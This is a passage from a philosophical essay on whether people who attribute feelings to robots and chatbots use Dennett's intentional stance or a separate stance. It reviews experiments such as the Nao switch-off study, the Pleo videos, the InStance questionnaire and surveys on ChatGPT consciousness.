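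Moods and bodily pains fit this pattern less well. A woman may be miserable for months without being miserable about anything in particular, and her friends still feel sorry for her. A defender of Dennett can treat her misery like the dental patient's toothache, as a wish for it to end together with the ways depressed people usually behave.

A more serious difficulty is that being about something doesn't seem to make a state matter. The dog's belief that the vet's door is blue is about the door, but nobody cares that the dog has it. The dog's fear matters because being afraid is bad for the dog. The sufficiency view has to explain why fear is bad for the dog in terms of what it wants, which is to get away and stop being afraid. But a chess computer that is about to lose also fails to get what it wants, and spectators don't pity it. A defender could answer that the computer has a single narrow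 goal, whereas the dog wants food, company and sleep, and fear disrupts all of them. People's reluctance to kill aliens with a complex way of life suggests that a wide range of desires can make a difference to whether they care.

Ida Halgren, whose work Phelan and Waytz summarise, suggests that the mental states people attribute depend on what they are trying to do. In a "doing mode" they may need to know someone's intentions but not their experiences, while in an "interactive mode" they need to understand what the person is going through. For example, a man trying to get his cat into a travelling basket thinks about where it will run. Once it is inside and howling, he thinks about how frightened it is. Dennett can accept this, since the intentional stance would let the man attribute both a plan to escape and fear to the cat.

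The sentences about Acme are a harder case for the sufficiency view. People were fairly comfortable saying that the company was upset about a court's ruling. That is an emotion about something, and attributing it would help an observer predict that Acme will appeal. Yet probably few of them felt sorry for the company. They might say they meant "upset" figuratively, although people do seem to mean it literally when they say what a company believes. Researchers could ask the same people whether a judge who knew how upset Acme would be was unkind to rule against it. If they insisted that the company really was upset but found the question about kindness absurd, then attributing an emotion about something would not be enough to make people care.

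## Whether caring about a machine requires believing that it feels

People will say that a company is upset without pitying it, but they often feel sorry for a robot even while saying that it feels nothing. The owner of the household robot may insist that it isn't frightened and still not press the switch.

A person who pities a robot with a trembling voice might be having an emotional response without attributing any mental state to it. The voice could upset her as a recording of a crying baby would, before she has formed any view of what the robot feels. She might also be making an as-if attribution, pitying the robot as she would pity a frightened heroine in a film. Or she might sincerely take the robot to be frightened but deny thinking so when asked, because she knows how silly it would sound.

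These explanations lead to different predictions. If only the voice affects her, the same plea in small print on a screen should not move her. If she is playing along, her concern should mostly end when the game does. If she sincerely believes that the robot is afraid, she has a reason to worry about it even when she is away and her brother is looking after it.

### Leaving the robot on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues gave 85 people, nearly all students, the chance to switch off a robot. The robot asked about half of them not to. Each participant first spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities together, and then the robot asked questions such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. Participants believed they were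 helping to test an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script. With some participants the robot was chatty and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with others it was businesslike and only confirmed that it had recorded their answers.

The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 participants, the robot responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would not brighten up again. With the other 42, it stayed silent. Thirteen people left the objecting robot on, and one left the silent robot on. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to this decision.

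The objection also made people hesitate. Those who tried to switch the robot off waited ten seconds on average if it had objected and just under five if it hadn't. People waited longest, about 14 seconds on average, when the businesslike robot objected, and only about six when the chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people needed time to make sense of a sudden outburst that clashed with their impression of a businesslike machine. But the waits for this robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, so a few very slow participants probably account for much of the difference. Hesitation also seems a poor measure of sympathy. People liked the chatty robot better, and liking it was associated with more stress after the decision but not with a longer wait.

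Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they had done so. Eight said they felt sorry for it because of its fear, and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as curiosity about what it would do next or worry about pressing the wrong thing. One man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good human being wouldn't want to cause it in anything or anyone.

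Most of the 14 mentioned what the robot said it feared or wanted, which suggests that they weren't just reacting to a noise. But people often explain an impulse by citing whatever reason is at hand. The answers also don't show whether anyone believed that Nao was afraid. A filmgoer can say that she cried because the heroine was frightened, without believing that the heroine exists. The researchers collected ratings of how alive and humanlike the robot seemed, but analysed only the ratings of how likeable it was.

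Participants also had little to lose by leaving the robot on, except possibly annoying the experimenter. Some understood the announcement as a request and others as a free choice, and those who thought they had a free choice gave up nothing by leaving it on. Even so, 30 of the 43 people who heard the robot plead tried to switch it off.

### Watching harm and doing it

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues recorded people's bodily reactions to videos of a small robot dinosaur called Pleo, in an experiment described in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023). A man fed and stroked the robot in one video, and punched it, choked it and banged its head on a table in the other. The second video aroused viewers more, and they later reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man. Horstmann and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study in which seeing Pleo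 or a human mistreated produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion.

Clark and Fischer argue that the viewers must have had a sentient being in mind, because people do not feel pity or anger for inert objects. The anger is weak evidence of this, since someone who watches a man take an axe to a piano may be furious with him. Pity is better evidence. Researchers could test how much of the reaction depended on seeing Pleo as a creature by adding a video in which the man smashes a radio just as violently. Measures of arousal and brain activity can't show on their own whether viewers had a sentient being in mind, because they record that a viewer reacted but not what she thought the robot felt.

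Sympathy for a robot has done little to stop people from hurting it when researchers asked them to. In a version of Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim, all twenty participants gave the strongest electric shock, although they showed compassion for the robot. Horstmann and colleagues compare this with 40 per cent in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. In another study, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while they hit it. Horstmann and colleagues note that Milgram's participants behaved similarly, and suggest that the laughter may have relieved tension.

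Many of Milgram's participants carried on after hearing a man beg them to stop, so obedience doesn't prove that these people thought the robot felt nothing. But more people obeyed when the victim was a robot, which suggests that its suffering mattered less to them. That would make sense if they sympathised with the robot but did not quite believe in its suffering.

### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer think people can sympathise with a robot and treat it as a social partner, while knowing that it is a machine, because they see it as a *depiction* of a social partner. People already see statues this way. Michelangelo's David is a block of marble that he shaped into a statue depicting David as a young man about to fight Goliath. A visitor can point at it and truthfully say "That is marble from Carrara" or "That is David" without contradicting herself.

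A social robot is likewise machinery that its designers have shaped into a figure depicting a character. Unlike David, the character is present here and now, so people can talk to it as they talk to a ventriloquist's dummy. Clark and Fischer distinguish between engaging with a character, or becoming absorbed in the pretence, and appreciating that it is a depiction. People normally do both. The audience at *Hamlet* is horrified when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but they know the actor is unhurt and don't call an ambulance.

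This accounts for pity without belief. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 150 women students watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, where a mother talks to her friends at her daughter's funeral. About a fifth of them cried. They were sad for the mother, M'Lynn Eatenton, and not for Sally Field, the actress who played her. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), their reply to critics, Clark and Fischer insist that such sadness is a real emotion, even though the character is fictional. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, similarly seem to care about it while knowing it is a machine. On an online forum, they wrote that they cared about Aibo as a pal or counted him as one of the family, yet three-quarters of their postings used words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

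Clark and Fischer could explain Horstmann's results by saying that the participants who spared Nao were acting within the pretence, as a child does when she tucks in her doll. They observe that Aibo's owners know that cutting the machine's power also stops the character's behaviour. Pressing Nao's button would likewise affect the frightened character, whereas a cinema audience can't affect M'Lynn Eatenton. This makes it less surprising that people acted on their pity for the robot. People sometimes act on their feelings even when they can't affect the character, and Clark admits that he shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television.

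The account works less well for people who don't realise they are looking at a depiction. In a comment on Clark and Fischer's article, Stibel and Barrett argue that a person from a thousand years ago would probably take a robot for an agent of some kind, since nobody had taught her what robots are. They also mention the Google researcher who was not playing along with a character when he argued in 2022 that a program he was talking to had become sentient.

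Other critics objected that people see robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer reply that people see something *as* a social agent only if it isn't really one, so these critics have in effect agreed that a robot depicts an agent. This doesn't follow. A walker who mistakes a scarecrow for a farmer at dusk sees it as a man, but she doesn't treat it as a depiction of one. Some people who pity robots may be making a similar mistake.

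A different worry is that some reactions happen before people have time to pretend. Byron Reeves, who helped to develop the theory that people respond to computers and other media as they do to real life, points out that viewers of a giant-screen film feel their stomachs rise when the camera flies over a mountain ridge, without needing to pretend that they are falling. Clark and Fischer accept that such automatic responses help to make robots engaging. A robot's scream could likewise startle someone who has no interest in the robot's character.

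### Switching stances

Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, were surprised that Clark and Fischer did not mention Dennett. They argue that a person who sometimes treats a robot as an agent and sometimes as a machine is switching between the intentional and design stances. She can do this without contradicting herself because a stance is a way of dealing with a system rather than a firm belief about what it is. Which stance she takes depends on her personality, her experience with robots and what she is trying to do.

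The two accounts can be compared using one of Clark and Fischer's examples. A robot called Smooth carried water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them, Beth, raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. She then leaned towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. The other two never spoke to the robot.

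Both accounts can explain why Beth changed her attitude so quickly and why her companions behaved differently. Veit and Browning would say that she stopped taking the intentional stance, and Clark and Fischer would say that she stopped engaging with the character. Neither account predicts who will play along. When Aibo greeted people and asked how they were, some asked how it was in return, while one man waited two seconds and told it to go straight.

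The toast is easier to explain as a response to a depiction. Smooth has no arms, so it could not lift a glass. Beth took its words seriously and ignored its missing arms, just as an audience ignores the fact that a dummy's eyes never move. She did both at the same moment, so switching stances doesn't explain her response. Nor did she have to predict anything, since she already had her water. The depiction account also better explains why viewers pitied Pleo. Veit and Browning say that taking the intentional stance towards a robot pet may have psychological and social benefits. That gives its owner a reason to take the stance, but it doesn't explain why a stranger watching the video would be upset.

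Dennett's stances do better when the machine doesn't represent anybody. Deep Blue had no face or personality for its programmers to depict, but its opponents still had to ask what it was trying to do. A person playing football with Honda's humanoid robot Asimo also has to consider what it can see and which goal it is attacking, because she can't predict its next pass just from knowing that it depicts a footballer.

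Veit and Browning regard the two accounts as complementary, and the accounts are easy to combine. A playgoer who knows that Hamlet wants to kill the king, and sees him mistake the man behind the curtain for the king, can predict that he will strike. She is taking the intentional stance towards a character she knows is fictional. Dennett's theory describes how she makes the prediction, and Clark and Fischer's describes what the prediction is about. Neither theory describes her horror when Hamlet kills the wrong man, but Clark and Fischer can at least point out that people often feel such things at the theatre.

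### Attributing a state and believing that it exists

Thellman and Ziemke separated the question of which mental states people attribute to a robot from whether people think it has any. In 2025, the philosopher Edoardo Datteri argued that it is unclear how anyone could attribute a mental state to a robot without believing the robot has it.

Datteri considers a man, John, who attributes to a robot the wish to kill him. He proposes, as the simplest answer, that attributing the wish to the robot just is believing that the robot has it. The attribution can't consist in John saying so or running away, since he might keep the thought to himself and stand still. If someone says that John treats the robot *as if* it wanted to kill him, Datteri takes this to mean that a belief that it does would best explain how John behaves.

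By this definition, a person who only plays along with the robot's fear doesn't attribute fear to it. Datteri classifies her by what she does believe. He calls ordinary people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states exist "folk-ontological stances", which are not stances in Dennett's sense. A realist believes that the robot is afraid, an eliminativist believes that it has no mental states, and an agnostic has no belief either way. A reductionist thinks that talk of the robot's fear is true because of something non-mental, such as a signal from a sensor. A fictionalist thinks that the robot is afraid only within a story, and most of the people Clark and Fischer describe would be fictionalists. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because an instrumentalist decides to speak of fear in order to predict what the robot will do, as Dennett's chess player speaks of the computer's desires.

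Datteri's disagreement with Thellman and Ziemke is partly about the word "attribute". They can still say that the chess player "attributes" desires to the computer, as long as they explain what they mean. Datteri's practical advice doesn't depend on his definition. A realist, a fictionalist and an instrumentalist might all say "the robot is afraid", and a researcher who recorded only their words would miss the difference between them. Datteri thinks this difference may affect how humanlike a robot seems, and so how people deal with it. For example, a robot will probably seem more humanlike to a nurse who believes that patients and robots both literally have fears than to a colleague who thinks the robot's "fear" is just a sensor reading.

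Thellman and Ziemke found no evidence that people's beliefs about whether robots really have mental states affect their predictions. Datteri answers that a lack of evidence is a reason to investigate. The case for investigating is stronger for sympathy than for prediction, because a realist, who believes that a robot really feels, has a reason to comfort it that an instrumentalist lacks.

But researchers can't measure these beliefs just by asking about them. Kahn and colleagues had 90 children and teenagers aged nine to 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, then interviewed them. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent said both. Thirty-eight per cent would not commit to an answer when asked whether it was a living being. Clark and Fischer explain this by saying that "Robovie" can refer to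 either the character, which has feelings, or the machine, which can be sold. That may be right, but the two answers don't conflict even if they are about the same thing, since people who are sure that horses have feelings still buy and sell them.

Matthew Rueben, another of Clark and Fischer's commentators, raises a more general problem. A survey question may be what first makes someone think about how she sees a robot. She may also play along, saying the robot has feelings the way she might tell a child that Father Christmas is on his way. Researchers would then mistake an as-if attribution for a sincere one.

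The opposite mistake is possible too. Datteri imagines a man who sees a dog in his living room and accepts his doctor's word that he is hallucinating. He may still believe that the dog is there as he leaves for the hospital. The household robot's owner could similarly accept an engineer's word that her robot feels nothing while still partly believing that it is frightened. People who sincerely attribute a mental state to a robot and then disown the attribution may be doing the same. Li and colleagues found that implicit and explicit measures of how much mind people see in a robot do not correlate. Hidden beliefs could explain this, but the implicit measures may instead pick up emotional reactions that involve no belief.

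Researchers might learn more by looking at what people do after the interaction ends. Suppose they told each of Horstmann's participants, as she left, that a technician would shut Nao down that evening unless she gave up part of her fee. A participant who had only been enjoying the pretence would have little reason to pay, because she would never see the robot again, but one who believed it was afraid of the dark would still have the same reason to keep it on as she had in the laboratory.

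### Pity and the two stances

If the robot's owner is only reacting to its voice, she is taking neither the intentional nor the phenomenal stance. She has not attributed a belief or a desire to the robot, and she doesn't regard it as a subject of experience, even if her heart is racing. Robbins and Jack treat involuntary arousal as a core part of the phenomenal stance, so they need a way to tell when it accompanies the stance and when it is only a reflex. Otherwise they would have to say that a man who jumps at a car alarm sees the car as conscious.

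As-if empathy is harder for Robbins and Jack to accommodate. They hold that the phenomenal stance requires a felt appreciation of what a state is like, and the students who cried at *Steel Magnolias* surely had one, since they understood the mother's grief and it hurt them to watch. But none of the students believed that anybody was grieving, and nobody can wrong a fictional character. Robbins and Jack could say that people sometimes take the phenomenal stance in pretence, just as a playgoer takes the intentional stance towards Hamlet. They would then have to admit that someone can take it with full feeling and not think she owes its object anything. If they reply instead that the stance also requires sincere belief, then felt appreciation is not enough to distinguish regarding something as conscious from imagining that it is.

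The same students are a problem for the sufficiency view. The intentional stance explains how they could tell what M'Lynn Eatenton wanted, but not why they wept. Dennett's personal stance doesn't explain this either, because they made no moral commitment to her. If Clark and Fischer are right, users who follow Papagni and Koeszegi's advice to treat machines as if they had intentions may pity a sufficiently engaging robot, whether or not pity helps them use it.

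People who sincerely believe that a robot is afraid may still be taking only the intentional stance toward it. Suppose that the 13 people who spared the objecting robot believed that it was afraid, and that this moved them to protect it. Their belief would seem to support the separate-stance view, since fear is an emotion. But Nao said what it was afraid of and what it wanted them to do, and the intentional stance has always covered fears and desires of that kind. Six of the people who left a robot on gave its will as their reason. Anyone who believed that it wanted to stay on might have spared it out of ordinary consideration, without asking whether its fear felt like anything.

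An experiment would have to separate attributing wishes to a robot from attributing feelings to it. One robot could say calmly that it would rather stay on, explain that it hasn't finished the timetable, and bargain for another ten minutes. Another could make no request but whimper whenever the lights went down. Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants what each robot wanted and what, if anything, it felt. A defender of Dennett would expect participants who thought both robots wanted equally strongly to stay on to treat them alike. If those participants switched off the bargaining robot but paid to keep the whimpering one running after they had gone home, he would have to explain the difference by something other than the robots' wishes.

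## How people attribute minds to robots and chatbots

In experiments, people have rated robots, predicted their behavior and worked alongside them. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether people see a mind in a machine at all. Few set out to test whether attributing feelings requires a separate stance or whether the intentional stance is enough, so their results help with that dispute only where the two views lead to different expectations.

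### What each view predicts

If the intentional stance is enough, people attribute mental states to a machine because doing so helps them predict its behavior. People with more reason to predict its behavior should then attribute more beliefs, desires and feelings to it. A strict follower of Dennett would limit this to states that help with prediction. Thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner as cheerful doesn't help anyone predict which room it will clean next, so the need to predict its behavior is no reason to think it cheerful. On a looser version of the view, people who begin to treat a machine as an agent attribute a whole mind to it, including cheerfulness.

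If the separate-stance view is right, the two kinds of attribution should have different causes and effects. Needing to predict what a machine will do should mainly lead people to attribute plans and beliefs to it, while loneliness, or hearing the machine whimper, should mainly lead them to attribute feelings. As for effects, people might blame a robot that seems to plan and comfort one that seems to feel.

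Differences in the effects of attributing mental states are weaker evidence of separate capacities than differences in the causes. A woman buying a used car may think the salesman believes that the gearbox is sound and wants his commission. Attributing the belief makes her trust him more and attributing the desire makes her trust him less, but she attributes both from the intentional stance. Different causes are not conclusive either, because people can use a single capacity for several motives. A man may phone his sister one evening because he is lonely, and the next because he needs her plumber's number.

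The best evidence for two stances would be that one cause led people to attribute more beliefs to machines but not more feelings, and another did the reverse. Dennett's theory could explain the first effect when attributing feelings doesn't help people predict what a machine will do, but it gives no reason to expect the second.

### Paying people to predict a robot

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues proposed that people anthropomorphise partly out of effectance motivation, the wish to understand and master their surroundings. In their fifth study, participants watched videos of a robot clearing dishes from a table, and those who could earn bonuses for predicting its behaviour saw more of a mind in it. Everyone watched the same videos, so the robot's behaviour can't explain the difference.

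The overall score can rise without a rise on every item, so a higher score may only appear to match what the sufficiency view predicts. If the five items that Theriault and Young mention were the only ones, and payment raised the ratings for intentions, desires and a mind of its own by one point each but didn't change those for consciousness and emotions, the average would still rise by 0.6 points.

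If the emotion ratings did rise, that would favour the looser version of the sufficiency view over the strict one, because knowing a robot's emotions does little to help people guess whether it will put the plates in a drawer or on the counter. The money may also have made people watch more closely. Researchers could check this by paying another group to remember the colour of the plates. If that group also saw more of a mind in the robot, attention would explain the result better than the need to predict.

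Psychologists have proposed other motives besides the need to predict. *Social Cognition Unbound* names three main influences on anthropomorphism: effectance motivation, the wish for social contact, and the knowledge about agents that a thing brings to mind. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) reviews evidence for the first two. People who like someone tend to attribute more of a mind to that person, and they attribute some mental states more readily to members of their own group. People who want more control over events often anthropomorphise God or see other people as especially thoughtful and deliberate.

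These findings suggest that both motives are real, but the separate-stance view also requires that each motive lead people to attribute a different kind of mental state. To test this, researchers could pay some participants to predict a robot's behavior, make others feel lonely by having them recall a time when friends left them out, and separately score how much participants attribute beliefs and feelings to the robot. If payment raised only the belief scores and loneliness raised only the feeling scores, that would be some evidence against the sufficiency view.

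### Three coins

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced the InStance questionnaire, which many later studies have used. It consists of 34 short stories about a humanoid robot called iCub, each told in three photographs. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) reproduces one in which iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The participant moves a slider between a mechanical explanation, that iCub is counting, and a mental one, that it "thinks it deserves more". A score of 0 means that she fully prefers the mechanical explanation, and 100 the mental one.

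The 106 Italian speakers who completed the questionnaire averaged 40.73, so they leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, 27 had an average above 50. Their answers bunched towards the two ends of the scale, which suggests that they usually chose one explanation over the other.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards robots, partly because the overall average score was significantly above zero. That test is too easy to pass, because nobody can score below zero and a modest number of mental explanations is enough to raise the average. The stories with high averages are better evidence. In the six that scored highest, the robot iCub is with one person, while in the two that scored lowest it is alone.

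It is less clear whether the scores measure how far people attribute feelings to the robot. Marchesi and colleagues explain that the questionnaire concerns states such as beliefs and desires, which are about something. But the mental explanation in one story is that iCub likes round objects, others describe it as surprised, and in another it thinks it deserves more coins, which sounds aggrieved. A participant who chooses these explanations may be imagining a robot with feelings or one with only goals, and a single score doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers could separate the two by offering different mental explanations for the same photographs, for example that iCub expected five coins, or that it is disappointed.

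Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the original stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together as a test. These fell into two groups: stories in which iCub interacts with a human, which averaged 50.78, and stories in which it is alone, which averaged 30.62. People who preferred mental explanations in one group tended to prefer them in the other, with a correlation of 0.55. The groups differ in setting and not in the kind of mental state, so they aren't evidence of two stances. The test never contrasts a belief with a feeling, so it can't show whether people attribute them in different ways.

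Spatola and colleagues also had participants rate iCub's character, and these ratings bear more directly on the dispute. People who favoured mental explanations rated iCub higher on agency, which included being self-reliant, and sociability, which included being warm, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.44. Those who wanted life to be predictable also rated iCub higher on both, with correlations of 0.31 for agency and 0.28 for sociability. If such people feel a greater need to predict a robot, this is roughly what one would expect on the sufficiency view.

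But a robot can seem warm without seeming to feel anything, and the pattern may arise because some participants give higher ratings than others. People who said they enjoyed complex problems also rated iCub higher on both scales and chose more mental explanations, although Spatola and colleagues had initially argued that such people should be less inclined to take the intentional stance.

Knowledge of robots might also affect what people attribute to them. Robbins and Jack's view implies that someone who understands a machine's workings will find it harder to feel for it but will still talk about its goals. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Intentional or Designed?*, cite a study by Roselli and colleagues in which robot experts were less inclined than people trained in psychotherapy to attribute intentionality to robots. If technical knowledge caused this difference, such knowledge also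 makes people less likely to talk about a robot's goals. But the cause may instead be the psychotherapists' training in explaining behaviour by what people think and want. In Marchesi and colleagues' sample, people familiar with robots scored 36.69 on average and the others 41.50, but the first group had only 17 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### A robot that burns the cake

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people judge a robot and a human doing the same things. Ninety university students in Sweden looked at pictures of a character called Ellis doing eight things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a seven-point scale of how intentional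 the behaviour was, the students rated the person's 4.14 and the robot's 4.16. They thought the person had somewhat more control over her actions (4.61 against 4.08).

The students also judged how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour, including a conscious goal, a personality trait and a passing state. Thellman and colleagues report similar ratings for the person and the robot in 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes and eight behaviours would give only 56 comparisons. One exception was personality, which students found a more plausible cause for the person than for the robot in five of the eight cases.

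The paper contradicts itself on undesirable behaviour. According to the results section, the students rated three of the four undesirable behaviours as *less* intentional in the robot, but according to the discussion, they rated three as *more* intentional. The ratings for goals fit the discussion better. For instance, students thought it unlikely that Ellis had burned the cake because of a goal, but they rated this as more likely when Ellis was a robot (2.3 against 1.4).

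The close match suggests that people readily explain a robot's behaviour in the terms they use for a person. It provides little evidence about whether they attribute feelings to robots, because the captions on two of the pictures told the students that Ellis was happy to be in the kitchen or frustrated over cooking. The students never had to decide whether a robot could be happy. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that someone might call the robot's baking intentional but doubt that it has any interest in a fantastic cake.

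Schellen and Wykowska point out that pictures and questionnaires record people's considered opinions rather than their reactions to a robot in the same room. They also describe less direct measures. Yamaji and colleagues built rubbish bins that rolled up to litter on the floor, then twisted and bowed. Children often put the litter in the bins, and the researchers concluded that the children had attributed intentions to them. Terada and Ito asked players whether they felt deceived when a robot did something unexpected in a game. Neither measure shows whether anyone thought the machine had feelings. A child can understand that she is meant to put litter in a bowing bin much as she understands that she is meant to use a flashing slot on a ticket machine.

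Other experimenters change what people believe about the machine. Participants who think they are playing an economic game with a computer cooperate less readily than those who think their partner is a person, and brain regions associated with social thinking are less active. Schellen and Wykowska hold that believing one's partner is human implies taking the intentional stance. But a player who learns that her partner is a person also comes to see that partner as someone who can plan and feel insulted, and who deserves fair treatment. If she then plays differently, the experiment doesn't show which of these beliefs made the difference.

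### Mental states without rationality

Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that these tests measure only half of the intentional stance. They test whether people attribute mental states to a robot, but someone who takes Dennett's stance also assumes that the robot will act rationally on those states. A pedestrian may believe that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her and still wait at the kerb because she doubts that it will act sensibly on that desire.

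Datteri thinks people could predict a machine's behaviour from the mental states they attribute to it without assuming it is rational. Suppose the battery light on a robot vacuum cleaner comes on, and its owner thinks it wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in the kitchen. She may expect the robot to head for the kitchen because that would be sensible. Or she may rely on a rule she has noticed, that whenever the robot wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. Such a rule would be equally useful if the robot did something pointless instead, such as turning in a full circle and stopping. Datteri calls relying on such a rule a "mentalistic design stance", because the owner attributes beliefs and desires to the robot but treats the way they produce behaviour as a mechanism.

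Conversely, people can expect a machine to behave rationally without attributing any mental states to it. Datteri takes this point from the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis", a method of predicting what a system will do by working out the best behaviour for its goal and surroundings. An engineer can say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees without supposing that it *desires* this.

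In earlier work, *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri described another way of thinking about machines. In their example, John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and hears Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might say that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan, or he might suppose that it converted his voice into the wrong text and then searched for the wrong song. Larghi and Datteri call the second explanation "folk-cognitivist". It involves representations, which are about something, but no beliefs or desires. They think ordinary people may reason this way now that words such as "data" and "memory" are in everyday use, but they leave the question to experiments.

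A low InStance score is hard to interpret. In one story, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. The mental explanation is that iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and the supposedly mechanical one is that it tracked her hand. Datteri notes that tracking a hand seems to require an internal state that represents the hand. A participant who chooses this explanation may therefore be attributing a simple kind of mind to iCub.

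Datteri is right that the tests don't show what people expect a robot to do next, but they capture a little more about rationality than he allows. In another story, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent is looking away. Someone who says iCub was trying to cheat has chosen an explanation in which leaning over makes sense as a way to win. To find out whether she expects iCub to keep cheating in ways that make sense, researchers would have to ask her what it will do when the opponent looks back.

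Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a ball going round an obstacle to reach a particular spot. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball took the same detour than when it went straight to the spot, although they had never seen it go straight. Apparently they expected it to take the sensible route. Researchers could show adults a robot taking a detour and ask them to predict its path once the way was clear.

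Datteri's mentalistic design stance also bears on the dispute about feelings. Suppose the owner of the household robot notices that it drops whatever it is carrying when it is frightened. This rule helps her predict when it will drop a plate, even though dropping a plate isn't a rational response to fear. Defenders of Dennett assign such regularities to the design stance. According to Datteri, though, the design stance as Dennett described it doesn't attribute mental states. If so, Dennett's list may lack a strategy that people use for prediction. That gap would give Robbins and Jack little support, because the owner can apply her rule without any felt appreciation of the robot's fear.

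### An apology from a warehouse robot

The separate-stance view also predicts that attributing feelings to a machine and attributing plans to it will have different effects on how people treat it. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, measured the two attributions separately, as Experience and Agency. They had 400 Americans each check the serial numbers of ten boxes that a robot fetched one at a time in a virtual warehouse. The robot made no mistakes for one group. For the other four groups, it brought the wrong box three times, and after each mistake it apologised, denied that the mistake was its own, promised to do better, or said nothing, depending on the group. Participants rated the robot's mind before the task, and their trust in it before and after each mistake.

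Esterwood and Robert expected an apology to work better on people who thought the robot could feel sorry, and a promise to work better on people who thought it had intentions. The results supported only the first expectation. After an apology, people who attributed more experience to the robot kept more of their trust in it, with a slope of 0.44. When the robot said nothing, the slope was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. Attributed agency made no detectable difference to trust after any of the responses, including the promise.

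A defender of the sufficiency view might answer that regret is about something. A robot that is sorry it brought the wrong box presumably wants to bring the right one, so anyone who attributes regret to it has a reason to expect more care next time. But a promise gives the same reason more directly, and promises were no more effective when people attributed more experience to the robot (the slope was −0.01). This seems to support Robbins and Jack, but the timing weakens that support, because the robot promised to do better and then made the same mistake twice more. Those mistakes proved the promise false without proving that the robot wasn't sorry.

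The robot's denials expressed no remorse, yet trust again held up better among people who attributed more experience to the robot. The slope was 0.32, although the difference from saying nothing wasn't statistically reliable. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who think a robot can feel find it more sincere, but such people may simply like robots and forgive them more readily. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because the researchers measured what people attributed to the robot and didn't try to change it.

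The analysis also didn't directly compare the effects of attributed experience and attributed agency, so it doesn't establish that they differed. Even if they did, Dennett could reply that states attributed from a single stance can affect trust in different ways, as belief and desire do in the example of the salesman's customer. A more persuasive experiment would change what people thought the robot felt, without changing what they thought it could plan, and then have it apologise.

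### From robots to ChatGPT

Many people attribute experience to chatbots, even when they communicate with them only in writing, without a trembling voice or pleading eyes to prompt them. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed people about ChatGPT. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two-thirds thought that such tools had some degree of consciousness and could have subjective experiences such as feelings and memories. TrendWatching puts the sample at 300. The survey records how people saw ChatGPT in its early years, and the proportion may well be different for the chatbots of 2026.

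The figure covers everyone who attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, so it may include people who thought it very unlikely to feel anything but didn't want to rule it out. It is also unclear what respondents meant by consciousness. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports the researchers' view that people outside the field don't understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. Pairing feelings with memories is odd here, because Gray and colleagues' respondents grouped memory with planning and self-control. Someone who calls ChatGPT conscious because it remembers the start of a conversation isn't necessarily claiming that it can suffer.

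People who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. The sufficiency view can explain this by frequent users' practice in predicting what the system will say, and the separate-stance view by the companionship they find in it. Or people who already think a chatbot has an inner life may use it more because they enjoy talking to it more. The survey doesn't favour any of these explanations, but it does show that familiarity with a machine need not make it seem more mechanical, since using a chatbot every day teaches a person very little about how it works.

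Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) come closer to the dispute in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They examine how trust relates to attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, and to attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. People can trust a chatbot in different ways. A student who relies on one to check her algebra needs to think it competent but needn't suppose that it feels anything. A widower who tells one about his wife may care more about whether it seems to sympathise than whether it reasons well.

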